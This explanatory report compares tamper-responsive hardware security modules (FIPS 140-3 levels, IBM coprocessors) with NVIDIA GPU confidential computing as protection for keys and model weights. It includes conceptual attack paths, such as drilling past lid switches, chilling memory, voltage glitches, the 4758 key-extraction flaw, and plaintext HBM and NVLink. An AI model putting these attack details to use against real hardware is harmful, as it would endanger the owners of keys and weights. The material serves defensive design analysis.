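# Tamper-responsive hardware security modules and GPU packages compared as protection against physical attack

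## Physical attack, tamper response and the four FIPS 140-3 levels

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. Banks keep the keys for card payments in HSMs, and the authorities that issue website certificates keep their signing keys there. The most heavily protected HSMs have sensors on every side and erase their keys when they detect drilling, cutting, freezing or excess voltage. An accelerator, such as a data-centre GPU, is a processor built for AI workloads. Its core is the GPU package, a sealed component mounted on a circuit board. The package contains the GPU die and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that holds a model's weights during computation. No GPU maker has published an equivalent defence for the package, although the owner of the weights may strongly want to keep them secret.

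Disk encryption and passwords would not protect the secrets on a running server from a technician left alone with it overnight. The server has already unlocked its disks and holds the keys in memory, and the technician doesn't need to log in. With the right equipment, the technician can open the case, clip probes to the wiring between processor and memory, and record the data that passes. Chilling the memory chips makes them keep their contents long enough after the power goes to be read in another machine. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage may make the processor skip a security check. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC noted in a technical specification on such attacks that a thief can copy information and leave the original in place (ISO/IEC, 2015).

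Guards, fences and cameras offer little protection here, because the technician works inside the area they protect. ISO/IEC classified those measures as environmental security, and operating-system permissions as logical security. In this scheme, physical security means a barrier around the computer itself.

### Terms

In FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic devices, the cryptographic boundary is the line around the hardware that a validation covers, and everything inside it makes up the cryptographic module. On a plug-in HSM card, the boundary might follow the metal cover over the components and exclude the bare edge of the board. The module has to protect its sensitive security parameters (SSPs), which are keys, passwords and similar data. Some SSPs are secret, such as a private signing key; FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, calls these critical security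 parameters (CSPs). Others are public, such as the key a module uses to check firmware updates. Anyone may read that key, but an attacker who replaced it could install their own firmware.

ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) treats an encrypted key as already protected. An HSM can store thousands of keys encrypted under a single master key, so when somebody breaks in, it only has to destroy the master key, which is a few dozen bytes long.

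Tamper resistance makes an intrusion slow or difficult, as a bank vault does, while tamper evidence, such as a torn seal, shows a later inspector that an intrusion happened. One material can provide both. According to Entrust's *Physical Security* guide, the small HSM inside the company's nShield Edge product sits in epoxy, which is hard to get through and shows the marks of an attempt. But a technician with a whole night has time to work slowly, and evidence helps only if the owner comes back to look, which may be after the copy has left the country.

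Tamper response is the automatic action a device takes when it detects tampering. It often includes zeroization, which is erasing secrets so that nobody can recover them, for instance by overwriting a key with zeros or random data, but it does not have to. According to Thales' HSM documentation page *Tamper Events*, an intrusion into the chassis halts the module and deactivates its active partitions (separate key stores within one device), but the module decommissions itself only if the owner has enabled a policy for this. Instead of storing their most important key, some devices derive it afresh by measuring the manufacturing variations in a circuit or structure called a physical unclonable function (PUF). In some designs, damage to the structure also destroys the key.

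Any response to a physical attack needs a sensor. A tamper mesh is a layer of fine conductors around a device, with a monitoring circuit that detects the electrical change when someone cuts or drills through it. Environmental failure protection (EFP) covers attacks that don't breach the enclosure. Its circuits shut the module down or erase its secrets when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, for example if someone packs the device in dry ice. A secure enclosure is the physical barrier together with its sensors, whether it surrounds a chip, a board, a server tray, a rack or a room.

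A trusted execution environment (TEE), by contrast, is a processor mode that isolates a workload from the machine's operator and software. A hospital could use one to analyse patient records on a cloud provider's server, and the provider's administrators, who control the operating system, could not read the records through it. Before sending the records, the hospital would ask for attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about its identity and the software it is running. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) describes an attestation record that can include hash values (short digital fingerprints) of firmware and other components, along with configuration settings and the values of fuses in the chip. An attacker could clip a probe to a wire on the circuit board without changing any of these values.

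### Who writes the requirements, and who tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, issues the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). FIPS 140-3 itself contains very little about enclosures. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page, it refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for the requirements and to a companion, ISO/IEC 24759, for the tests. For each requirement, the companion lists the documents that the vendor must supply and the procedure that the laboratory must follow. NIST amends both texts through the SP 800-140 series of special publications and interprets them in implementation guidance that it updates over time. People who want the exact wording of the physical requirements generally have to buy the ISO text. NIST has tried to make access easier, and its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* page records more than 150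 copies of the ISO standards made available to applicants.

A notice in the Federal Register (2019) limited the standard to information outside national security systems and made the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US and Canadian governments run together, the validation authority. Independent laboratories accredited by government test the modules, not CMVP staff. During testing, a module may appear on a public list of implementations under test, but CMVP has no detailed information about it at that stage. The list that NIST updated on 28 November 2026 included a chip family from AMD and the cryptographic module of a cockpit voice and flight data recorder. Once the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. The laboratory pays a fee, and CMVP reviews the report and discusses any comments with the laboratory. If the answers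 satisfy CMVP, it issues a validation and adds the module to a public database.

The predecessor, FIPS 140-2 (NIST, 2001), had the same four levels but set out the requirements in its own text. Many HSMs still in service earned their certificates under it. NIST's schedule let agencies use modules with active FIPS 140-2 certificates in new systems until 21 September 2026, after which the certificates move to a Historical List. The move does not change an HSM's mesh or sensors. Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, a post for the software company CIQ, explains that the modules keep running but that federal agencies "should not include" historical ones in new procurements.

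ISO/IEC published the third edition of 19790 in February 2025, with reworded requirements and a new annex on secure development and manufacture, but NIST's transition page, updated on 13 April 2026, still names the 2012 edition. The new text will probably need some interpretation before NIST adopts it. According to *Highlights from ICMC 2025*, by the testing laboratory atsec, Carolyn French devoted a session at that industry conference to "gray areas" in the new edition, whose new concepts include device attestation. For now, a module "validated to FIPS 140-3" has met the 2012 requirements, as ISO/IEC corrected them in 2015 and NIST amended them.

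### Physical security at Levels 1 to 4

The standard sorts hardware by construction. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit. A multiple-chip module has several on a board and can be embedded in a larger machine, like an expansion card, or standalone in its own box. Most HSMs are multiple-chip modules, and an accelerator board with its memory and power regulators would be one too, so the levels below are described for that construction. atsec (2019) tabulated the FIPS 140-3 requirements for each level, and *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), the NIST publication that amends the test procedures, gives the details for temperature, voltage, hardness and erasure.

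Level 1 places almost no requirements on the enclosure. The components must be production-grade, meaning tested to their operational specifications, and the chips need standard passivation, a thin protective layer of a material such as silicon dioxide that ordinary chips already have. Most commercial server boards would easily meet these physical requirements. No physical event triggers erasure at this level. The module must still come with a method of erasing its unprotected SSPs, but a person may carry it out by following a written procedure. To check the method under Schaffer's procedure, the laboratory tester notes which SSPs are present, starts the erasure, and then attempts cryptographic operations with each unprotected SSP to confirm that none still works.

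Level 2 adds tamper evidence. The covering or enclosure must show marks after an attempt to get in, and it must be opaque enough that nobody can study the internal workings by eye. FIPS 140-3 relaxed the opacity requirement slightly, and the material may now be translucent in visible light, according to the chip maker AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) primer. There is still no physical trigger for erasure, so if the technician lifts the cover, the seal tears but the module keeps running with its keys in place. From this level upwards, however, the module must do the overwriting itself when it receives an erasure command. Testers check the seals by hand. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate validation, excludes physical tests from its scope and gives the example of checking whether a tester can remove a tamper sticker without leaving a trace.

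Tamper response is first required at Level 3, and only for removable covers and doors. The module must detect when one is opened and immediately zeroize all its unprotected SSPs. Everywhere else, the enclosure or a coating over the components only has to be strong and resist direct probing through openings such as ventilation slots. A module cast in a solid block of epoxy has no removable cover to monitor. An attacker who cuts through the side wall of a Level 3 box has to get through hard material and may leave visible damage, but the standard does not require a sensor there.

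At Level 3, the laboratory accordingly tests strength. Schaffer's amendments require the tester to verify hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures of the module's intended range, which covers storage and distribution as well as operation. This guards against an attacker who chills or heats the module, since a potting compound that is tough at room temperature may turn brittle in a freezer or soften under a heat gun. The tester also triggers erasure and verifies that it finishes too quickly for anyone to compromise the SSPs. The requirement sets no specific time limit, so the vendor argues for a particular speed, and the tester must demand more information if the argument leaves doubt.

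For temperature and voltage, a Level 3 vendor can either use EFP, with circuits in every unit that continuously measure both, or choose environmental failure testing (EFT), in which the laboratory takes the module beyond its normal range and observes the result. In the cold test, for example, the tester lowers the temperature from normal until the module shuts off or erases its unprotected SSPs. A module that passes EFT may have no temperature sensor, and buyers rely on later units failing as safely as the one tested in the laboratory.

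At Level 4, tamper detection covers the whole enclosure. atsec's table lists a "tamper detection and response envelope" as a requirement, so unlike at Level 3, a hole in any wall must trigger erasure, even away from a door. Such an envelope is usually built with a tamper mesh. Schaffer lists EFT for Level 3 only, so EFP is compulsory at Level 4. The module must also have some mitigation against fault induction, which ISO/IEC defines as changing the behaviour of hardware with transient voltages, radiation, lasers or skewed clock signals. A vendor can meet this mitigation requirement without showing that every possible fault attack fails.

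At Level 4, the laboratory repeats the Level 3 hardness tests and also examines the envelope. This examination is destructive, because the convincing way to check a mesh is to breach it and then check whether the keys are still there. Validating a Level 4 device therefore destroys samples, which is a minor loss for a card but a larger one for a whole server. In September 2025, NIST added an entry on reusing physical test evidence to its implementation guidance (*FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*).

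Under EFP, a Level 3 or Level 4 module that goes outside its temperature or voltage range may either zeroize its unprotected SSPs or shut down. Shutting down prevents an attacker from making the module misbehave, but it does not itself erase anything, and cold memory retains its contents without power. A shutdown alone is easier to justify at Level 4, where the envelope still protects the chips, than in a Level 3 box whose walls have no sensors. NIST requires vendors to state their choice and the temperature limits in the module's security policy, a public document that accompanies the certificate.

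### Overall level, boundary and attacker

The standard covers eleven areas, including physical security, authentication, software and firmware security, self-tests and life-cycle assurance. The laboratory rates each area separately, and a module's overall level is the lowest of these ratings. For example, an HSM with a complete detection envelope whose operators log in with a personal account and a password would have Level 4 physical security but only Level 3 overall, because Level 4 requires multi-factor authentication and Level 3 requires only identification of the individual operator. An HSM sold as "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" might therefore have a mesh on all sides, or only a switch under the lid and a lot of epoxy. The physical security rating distinguishes the two. A module rated Level 4 overall, however, must have Level 4 physical security.

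Even a Level 4 physical rating applies only to what is inside the cryptographic boundary, which the vendor proposes. Schaffer lists circuit boards, processors, memory, power supplies, connectors, potting material and enclosures among the things that can lie within it. The vendor must supply a block diagram that shows the boundary and labels every connection with the type of information it carries, so a reviewer can see which connections cross the boundary. But the boundary need not include the rest of the computer. NIST's implementation guidance has an entry on sub-chip cryptographic subsystems, modules that occupy only part of a single chip. An accelerator could contain a validated module of this sort while its HBM and circuit board wiring remained outside the validation.

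In its primer, AMD describes monitoring functions on its chips that can erase a key when they detect tampering, but it leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the finished product. Under the rules in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*, vendors may not claim physical security equivalence between modules with different cryptographic boundaries, so that company cannot reuse the physical rating of such a module. Putting an HSM's mesh around a GPU board would create a new module, and a laboratory would have to test its enclosure.

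A security level belongs to a particular module with a particular boundary, which comparisons between HSMs and TEEs sometimes obscure. *Design and Comparison of Hardware Architectures for FIPS 140-Certified Cryptographic Applications* (2025) credits both enterprise HSMs and cloud enclaves, which are a form of TEE, with Level 3 assurance. Running a workload in a processor's protected mode does not add a lid switch, and the server around the processor may have an ordinary steel cover with two thumbscrews.

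Model weights do not fit the standard's definition of a critical security parameter (CSP), which is information whose disclosure or modification can compromise the security of the module. Leaking the weights harms their owner but does not affect the module's cryptography. The erasure tests also cover only sensitive security parameters (SSPs). An accelerator in a Level 4 enclosure could therefore pass by destroying its keys while leaving unencrypted weights in working memory. Destroying the key is enough to protect weights in encrypted storage, but to protect weights in use the designer must also clear working memory or cut its power, which the standard does not require.

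The levels also do not estimate how much money, time or skill an intruder would need. A Level 4 rating means that the module met a set of requirements and passed the associated tests, not that it would hold out for a week or against a national laboratory. In the 2012 edition, ISO/IEC stated that compliance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and the 2025 edition has much the same warning. Attacks that read a key from fluctuations in power consumption, without touching the case, fall under non-invasive security, which is rated separately. Results can also vary between testers. In the 2015 specification, ISO/IEC attributed incomparable results in hardware evaluation partly to uneven competence among evaluators, and offered common standards as a remedy.

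How much of this protection a machine needs depends on where it is kept. Under the same specification, a computer in surroundings with a known degree of security may need only a simple detection mechanism for catching insiders, or no defences of its own. A portable device that its owner might lose needs far more. Accelerators fall between these cases because they usually sit in guarded buildings, but the people with access to them often work for someone other than the owner of the model weights.

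## IBM's cryptographic coprocessors: a Level 4 module in detail

IBM has sold Level 4 HSMs since the late 1990s, as cards that plug into a server or mainframe. Their public security policies describe in unusual detail what the hardware does under attack. IBM offers one recent card, the 4769, on its Z mainframes as the Crypto Express7S, according to NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021). NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists its successor, the 4770, at Level 4 overall under FIPS 140-2.

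The 4770 has two circuit boards. One holds the battery and the other does the processing. IBM (2023) described a "tamper-detection matrix" in the card's security policy that triggers erasure when something penetrates it. This matrix is a tamper mesh, and IBM doesn't publish the pattern of its conductors.

### A drill through the mesh

Suppose a thief pulls a 4770 out of a bank's server and drills into it. The battery keeps the sensors running without power from the server. When the drill bit cuts a conductor, the tamper controller circuit registers what IBM calls a hard tamper and overwrites the card's internal key storage with zeros or random values. The application firmware is not involved, so a crashed or malicious program on the card could not delay the erasure.

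The most important keys are stored in battery-backed memory that clears in less than a millisecond. A drill advancing at one millimetre per second would move less than a thousandth of a millimetre in that time. The tamper response also clears the card's working memory, which holds customers' keys while they are in use, and the buffers that carry data between components.

Flash memory is slow to erase, and the design doesn't depend on erasing it. The card stores its long-term private keys in flash only in encrypted form, and keeps the keys that decrypt them in the fast-erasing memory. A thief who reached the flash chip after that memory was erased would find firmware, public keys and ciphertext.

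IBM's firmware keeps most of the bank's own keys on the server, encrypted under a wrapping key that the card holds, and uses them inside the card when an application needs them. Administrators can export the wrapping key in several shares. A set number of shares is needed to rebuild it, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. If the card has to be replaced, the bank can load the shares into a new one and continue using its keys. Without exported shares, the keys on the server might be impossible to decrypt.

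The drilled card never works again, because its startup code cannot finish without the secrets that the controller erased. If the card is still in a server, the administrator will probably notice that it fails to initialize. IBM advises checking which type of tamper event the card reports and comparing it with other logs. An owner who wants to wipe the card's persistent keys, for example before throwing it away, also has to trigger a hard tamper deliberately, which makes the card permanently unusable.

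### Voltage, heat and cold

The tamper controller also responds to conditions that leave the mesh intact. Here IBM distinguishes hard tampers from soft ones, in which the card goes into reset and stays there until the reading returns to normal. A soft tamper destroys no secrets. The policy gives these thresholds:

| Reading | Soft tamper: reset, keys survive | Hard tamper: keys erased, card dead |
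|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | below 0 °C | below −38 °C |
| High temperature | above 83 °C | above 90 °C |
| 5 V supply, low | below 4.76 V | none listed |
| 5 V supply, high | above 5.89 V | above 6.28 V |
| 3.3 V supply and battery, high | none listed | above 4.2 V |
| Battery, low | none listed | below 2.4 V |

Each figure has a tolerance, which is ±3 °C for the lowest temperature. A temperature change that is too fast also counts as a hard tamper, though IBM doesn't specify the rate. This trigger would presumably catch someone who pours liquid nitrogen over the card to try to freeze the memory before the sensor gets cold.

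The gap between the two columns protects the owner from accidents. If a server fan fails and the card reaches 84 °C, the card stops, gives off less heat and may well cool down before it reaches 90 °C. Similarly, the 5 V supply has no hard lower limit, because the card would otherwise destroy itself whenever someone switched the server off. If an attacker changes the voltage slightly to make the processor skip an instruction, the card resets first and is then running no code whose errors the attacker could exploit.

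The laboratory tested the hardness of the enclosure at −42 °C and 93 °C, which are just outside the hard tamper limits, even with the tolerances added. If an attacker tries to make the enclosure brittle or soft by cooling or heating it beyond the tested range, the module will therefore erase its keys before it leaves that range.

The battery powers both the memory and the tamper sensors while the card is in a warehouse or a delivery van. IBM initializes each card at the factory, and from then on the card contains secrets, such as the private key that proves it is genuine. Without a battery, the fast-erasing memory would lose those secrets and the card would arrive unusable. If the battery powered only the memory, a thief could open the card in transit with the secrets still inside.

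An attacker might therefore target the battery, but removing it or letting it run down counts as a hard tamper once the voltage falls below 2.4 V. Memory can often hold its contents at voltages too low for other circuits, so a threshold well above zero lets the controller erase the keys while it still has the power to do so. However, an owner who forgets to replace the battery can destroy a working card. In its inspection table, IBM tells owners to check for a low battery as often as possible and to replace it as soon as possible.

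IBM doesn't explain the lower temperature limit, but the likely reason is that cold slows the leakage of charge from memory cells, so chilled memory keeps its contents for a while without power. Cutting the power alone would therefore not be enough to erase the keys. The 4770 also overwrites the memory, which doesn't depend on leakage, and does so before the temperature drops much below −38 °C. An attacker can still cool the card to −30 °C without losing the keys, but would then have to get through a mesh that is still working.

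### The IBM 4758 with and without a mesh

An older product, the IBM 4758, shows the mesh's own contribution most clearly. IBM introduced it in August 1997, and in November 1998 it became the first device to reach Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the standard in force at the time. In 2000 IBM released a faster generation in two versions, the Model 2 and the Model 23, both with a 99 MHz processor and 32 kilobytes of battery-backed memory.

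IBM designed the Model 2 for Level 4 and gave it a conductive mesh. According to IBM (2000), circuitry that was always active detected penetration and erased the secrets almost instantly by "crowbarring" the memory, or short-circuiting its power supply. The Model 23, meant for Level 3, had almost the same protection circuitry, but IBM (2000) wrote in its policy that the main trigger was a cover contact "instead of a conductive mesh". Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* (2000) lists Level 4 for the Model 23 in areas such as roles and module design, so physical security lowered its overall rating.

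The Model 23's policy says that "many" physical penetrations will trigger the contact, while the Model 2's policy refers to penetrations without that qualifier. IBM doesn't list the exceptions, but they follow from the design, since a contact detects the movement of a cover. It would probably miss a narrow hole drilled through the metal some distance away, and a fine needle pushed through the hole onto a wire between processor and memory. It might also miss someone who cut an opening in one side and left the cover in place. Both models responded to abnormal temperature and voltage, so the cheaper sensor didn't make freezing the card any easier.

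The difference also affects how far a remote user can trust the card's signatures. At the end of manufacture, each 4758 generated a pair of keys, and IBM signed a certificate stating that the public key belonged to an untampered card. The private key stayed in the battery-backed memory. A break-in that set off the sensors destroyed it, so the card could no longer sign as a genuine 4758. Unlike ordinary attestation, a valid signature was therefore evidence about the hardware's physical condition as well as its software. But that evidence depended on the sensors detecting a break-in. On a Model 23, an attacker with a needle in the right place could leave the signing key intact, and the card would still produce valid signatures.

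### Level 3 HSMs from Amazon and Utimaco

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses its own HSMs to hold the keys for its Key Management Service, which customers use to encrypt data in the AWS cloud. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) quotes the published documents for this HSM, which had a Level 3 physical rating. The HSM's cryptographic boundary is the chassis of the whole appliance, a hard metal box with a removable cover. An internal tamper switch triggers erasure. The documents describe no mesh, so an attacker who went through the metal instead of removing the cover might avoid the switch, as on the Model 23.

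The AWS appliance keeps its key material only in volatile memory. This makes a stolen unit easier to protect, because the keys disappear once the power has been off for long enough. Amazon has to reload them from somewhere else when the machine restarts, which is easier to organise for a cloud provider with many such machines than for a bank with two.

Level 3 covers a fairly wide range of hardware. The Atalla Cryptographic Subsystem, an embedded HSM that Utimaco sells, has three microcontrollers devoted to monitoring its physical security, according to NIST's *Certificate #4992*. It has an overall Level 3 rating under FIPS 140-3, and its certificate lists no exception for physical security. An earlier module of the same name reached Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. According to NIST's *Certificate #930*, that module moved to the Historical List because of a change in the rules for random number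 generators, which is unrelated to its enclosure.

### The record of attacks

The designers of flexHEG, a proposed tamper-responsive enclosure for AI accelerators, have mentioned a successful attack on an older IBM coprocessor. They probably mean the 4758. The well-documented attack on that card went through its software interface and left the enclosure untouched.

*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (Clayton and Bond, 2001) describes an attack on the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the card's default financial software. Triple DES (3DES) was then the standard cipher for protecting cash machine traffic. The CCA was supposed to prevent any single employee from stealing a key. Two security officers each loaded one part of the key, and the card combined the parts with an exclusive-or, so that either part alone revealed nothing about the key.

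The weakness lay in what the software's commands allowed a user to do without involving a second employee. CIRCL's *CVE-2001-0856* (2001), an entry in a public register of software flaws, describes how an attacker with permission to combine key parts could create a 3DES exporter key by brute force, trying keys until one fitted. The card uses an exporter key to encrypt other keys so that they can travel to another machine. An attacker who knows the exporter key's value can have the card export a valuable key under it, then decrypt the result on an ordinary computer.

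In a fuller account, Clayton and Bond (2003) described how they set out to perform the attack on a real 4758 in a simulated bank. Their target was a PIN derivation key. The CCA calculated a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number under such a key and converting the last few bytes to decimal digits, so anyone with the key could work out the PINs of the bank's customers.

According to CIRCL's entry, the attacker needs "physical access to the system", which means access to the computer that the card serves, not to the inside of the card. The attack used only commands that the card accepted, so the mesh had nothing to detect. Only cards running the CCA were vulnerable, according to the University of Cambridge pages on the attack. The 4758's Level 4 validation covered the hardware and the two lowest layers of software, but not the CCA, a financial application that customers added later.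 IBM's 4770 policy includes the application firmware in the validated configuration, but that doesn't guarantee that the commands are free of such flaws.

According to the same University of Cambridge pages, no physical attack known in 2001 gave access to the 4758's keys. Twenty years later, Staat and colleagues cited an analysis by the security engineer Ross Anderson that also found good protection against physical attack. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because manufacturers in this field still tend to rely on secrecy, and details of the devices and of attacks on them are hardly ever made public, as Staat and colleagues also observed. A criminal or an intelligence service that had found a way through the mesh would have little reason to publish it.

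### Level 4 modules with a current validation

An often-quoted count of four Level 4 modules dates from April 2025 and is no longer reliable. The 21 September 2026 deadline for FIPS 140-2 certificates has since passed, and IBM's coprocessors have dropped off the active list. The 4769's certificate and NIST's *Certificate #3164*, for the older 4767, now list "sunsetting" as the reason for their historical status. The 4770's certificate had the same deadline.

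NIST's active list of 4 December 2026 has 771 certificates, and none of the named entries is an IBM coprocessor. The only IBM hardware named on the list is two flash storage modules. Two hardware entries, certificates 5501 and 4987, have no vendor or name, so it is just possible that one of them is an IBM card.

The best candidate for a current Level 4 validation is Private Machines' ENFORCER R2, which received its certificate on 9 November 2026. NIST's *Certificate #3932*, for the earlier R1, describes a "physically secure, Level 4 enclosure" that erases its secrets immediately after a tamper event. The active list doesn't show security levels, so it isn't enough to confirm that the R2 has the same rating or to update the earlier total of four.

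A module may lack a certificate mainly because it is still waiting for review, rather than because of a fault in the product. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) shows that the R2 was already awaiting review on 7 September 2025, fourteen months before its validation.

### Why a mesh suits a small card

IBM's cards are easier to wrap than most computers. The 4770 is a short expansion card, so its mesh has only a small area to cover without gaps. Staat and colleagues noted that even at this size, IBM's manufacturing process has many intricate steps and needs intensive quality control. They thought it would be difficult to extend the same techniques to a complete server case, partly because ageing and environmental changes make a large sensor less reliable. Reliability matters because a false alarm makes a card like the 4770 unusable.

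The sealed envelope limits how much heat the card can give off, because it can't have ventilation slots and all the heat has to pass through the covering. The 4770 takes its operating power from the expansion slot, which can supply at most 75 watts, and IBM also makes a low-power version. A card that gave off much more heat would need thick metal or liquid-cooling pipes through the protected surface to stay well below the 83 °C limit.

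The mesh must leave room for every wire that enters the envelope, and an attacker can try to inject or pick up a signal on each one. The 4770 needs the slot's data and power connections, the battery supply, some serial lines and an input for an external warning sensor. Its USB port is unused. With so few connections, a designer can protect each one carefully. University of Cambridge slides on the 4758 list filters on its power lines and shielding against radio emissions.

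The amount of secret data is also tiny. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so the 32 kilobytes of battery-backed memory in the Model 2 could have held about a thousand of them. A small battery can preserve that much data for years, and a simple circuit can erase it before a drill moves noticeably. The customers' encrypted keys can stay on the server, because the card only needs to decrypt one or two at a time.

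Nobody needs to open the card during its working life. A mesh can't be resealed once opened, and the 4770 has no maintenance role, the FIPS term for an operator who services the hardware. When something inside fails, the owner buys another card.

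## NVIDIA data-centre GPUs: what the package protects and what it leaves exposed

An AI server has few of the features that make IBM's cards easy to wrap. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a test server in which each GPU can draw 1,100 watts, about fifteen times the limit of the slot that powers an IBM 4770. An AI server also holds much larger secrets, and technicians need to get at the hardware to replace failed parts.

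NVIDIA's published defences, which it calls confidential computing, are mainly cryptographic. They create a trusted execution environment (TEE) that starts in the server's main processor and extends into the GPU. Three generations support it: Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (including the B200 and B300) and Vera Rubin, which pairs a Vera processor with a Rubin GPU. The protection is optional. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes standard operation as a mode in which none of the encryption is active.

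With confidential mode on, the owner of a model supplies encrypted weights, and a key-management service releases the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them under a different key to send them to the GPU, which holds them decrypted in HBM while the model runs. The service may well keep its keys in an HSM, so a key that was stored behind a tamper mesh can be used to decrypt weights on a server without one.

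### The GPU die: fused keys, boot checks and erasure

NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses on each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture, according to Nertney. The die also contains a root of trust, a fixed starting point for checking everything that loads afterwards. It lets the GPU run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware then blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. If an attacker rewrote the firmware stored on the circuit board, the GPU wouldn't start.

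The GPU generates a new attestation key at each full reset and certifies it with the identity key. The user's software sends a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns this number in a signed report with measurements of its firmware and settings, and a verifier compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. The random number stops an attacker from passing off an old report as a new one.

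Unlike the 4758's battery-backed signing key, a key stored in fuses survives any intrusion that leaves the chip working. A GPU with a probe soldered to its board could therefore still sign a valid report.

The GPU erases its memory when an administrator switches confidential mode on or off. It resets and locks the memory until the firmware has overwritten it, along with the registers and on-chip memory. Nertney presented this as a defence against cold boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine quickly and reads what remains in memory. The session keys that protect traffic to the GPU also disappear when the GPU resets or the virtual machine shuts down.

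Erasing the weights need not take long, either. The latest Blackwell GPUs have 288 gigabytes of HBM, and VentureBeat lists their memory bandwidth as about 8 terabytes per second. Overwriting all of that memory would therefore take at least 36 milliseconds. A drill advancing at one millimetre per second would move about 0.04 millimetres in that time. But NVIDIA documents neither a sensor that would start the erasure during a break-in nor a battery that would let it finish if the attacker cut the power.

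It is less clear whether the die has sensors to detect voltage glitches and other induced faults. NVIDIA's lists of threats for Hopper and Blackwell don't name these faults. GPUs slow down or switch off when they overheat, which protects the hardware but would not help against cold or a brief dip in voltage. NVIDIA may have fitted fault detectors without describing them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), who studied the security of NVIDIA's confidential computing, listed proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles for outside researchers.

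### HBM: plaintext inside a package that is hard to open

On Hopper, the weights in HBM are in plaintext. Firewalls in the GPU prevent the host's software from reading them but don't encrypt the signals on the wires. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the HBM because it considers memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers. An interposer here is a thin adapter that an attacker inserts into a connection to record the traffic.

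A DDR5 memory module in an ordinary server plugs into a socket with 288 contacts, spaced a little under a millimetre apart. An attacker can remove the module, insert an interposer and put the module back on top. An HBM stack has no socket and sits next to the GPU die on a layer of silicon that contains the wiring between them. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, and the contacts underneath it are only tens of micrometres apart. The attacker would have to cut into the package and tap enough of these lines without breaking the others. They would also have to keep the GPU running, which can't be done for long without the cooler that covers the package.

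The stack is also bonded in place, so a technician can't chill it and move it to another machine like a socketed module.

This tamper resistance is largely a side effect, since chip designers put memory in the package for speed. The package has no documented response to tampering. An attacker with a well-equipped laboratory could buy GPUs of the same model to practise on, and a failed attempt on the real target would ruin the GPU without triggering any erasure. NVIDIA hasn't published a measurement of how much time or equipment a successful attempt would take.

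### Whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that the B100, an early Blackwell GPU, introduces encryption for HBM and NVLink, the high-speed connection between GPUs. The researchers ran their GPU experiments on an H100 and could not test this claim because no cloud provider offered the B100 with confidential computing at the time.

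NVIDIA's documents confirm the claim about NVLink but not the one about HBM. In the release notes for its confidential computing software, NVIDIA (2025) stated that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts transactions between the GPU and "external video memory DRAM". That card's memory is in separate chips on the circuit board, where the wiring is much easier to probe. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, is almost identical but lacks that sentence. NVIDIA therefore probably encrypts memory traffic only where it leaves the package.

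NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on Hopper refers to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", although Hopper's HBM is not encrypted. The same line in later white papers is therefore not evidence that Blackwell encrypts its HBM.

The performance figures fit this reading but add little support for it. Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4–8% on the H100 and expected memory encryption to make the B100 slower. NVIDIA later measured a loss of 1–7.5% on the B300 and attributed such losses to submitting work securely and moving data between processor and GPU. However, it gave the same explanation for Blackwell GPUs in general, including the RTX PRO 6000, which does encrypt its memory.

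NVIDIA's technical description of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, lists encryption for device connections over PCIe, NVLink between GPUs, and NVLink-C2C, which joins processors to GPUs and to each other. The list omits the bus to HBM, although VentureBeat wrote that the rack "encrypts every bus". NVIDIA's product page states that the system "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which would be true of access control alone. Encrypting the HBM would also be a bigger job than encrypting the links, because each Rubin GPU exchanges about 22 terabytes per second with its HBM, roughly six times what it exchanges over NVLink.

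### The circuit board and the links between chips

An attacker can reach the parts outside the package without cutting into anything. The circuit board carries the GPU's power supply, its stored firmware and several management connections. One of these is JTAG, which engineers use to debug chips and which NVIDIA disables in confidential mode. Another leads to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. The GPU restricts the BMC to basic information about the card's health.

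Hopper leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs exposed. When a customer uses eight Hopper GPUs together in NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, the traffic between them is in plaintext. If a model is split across the GPUs, this traffic includes intermediate results and, in some training setups, the weights. The alternative is one GPU per virtual machine, which is slow for large models, so customers with such models have a strong reason to accept plaintext links. Chrapek and colleagues cited a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for data passing between these virtual machines, compared with 40 without confidential computing.

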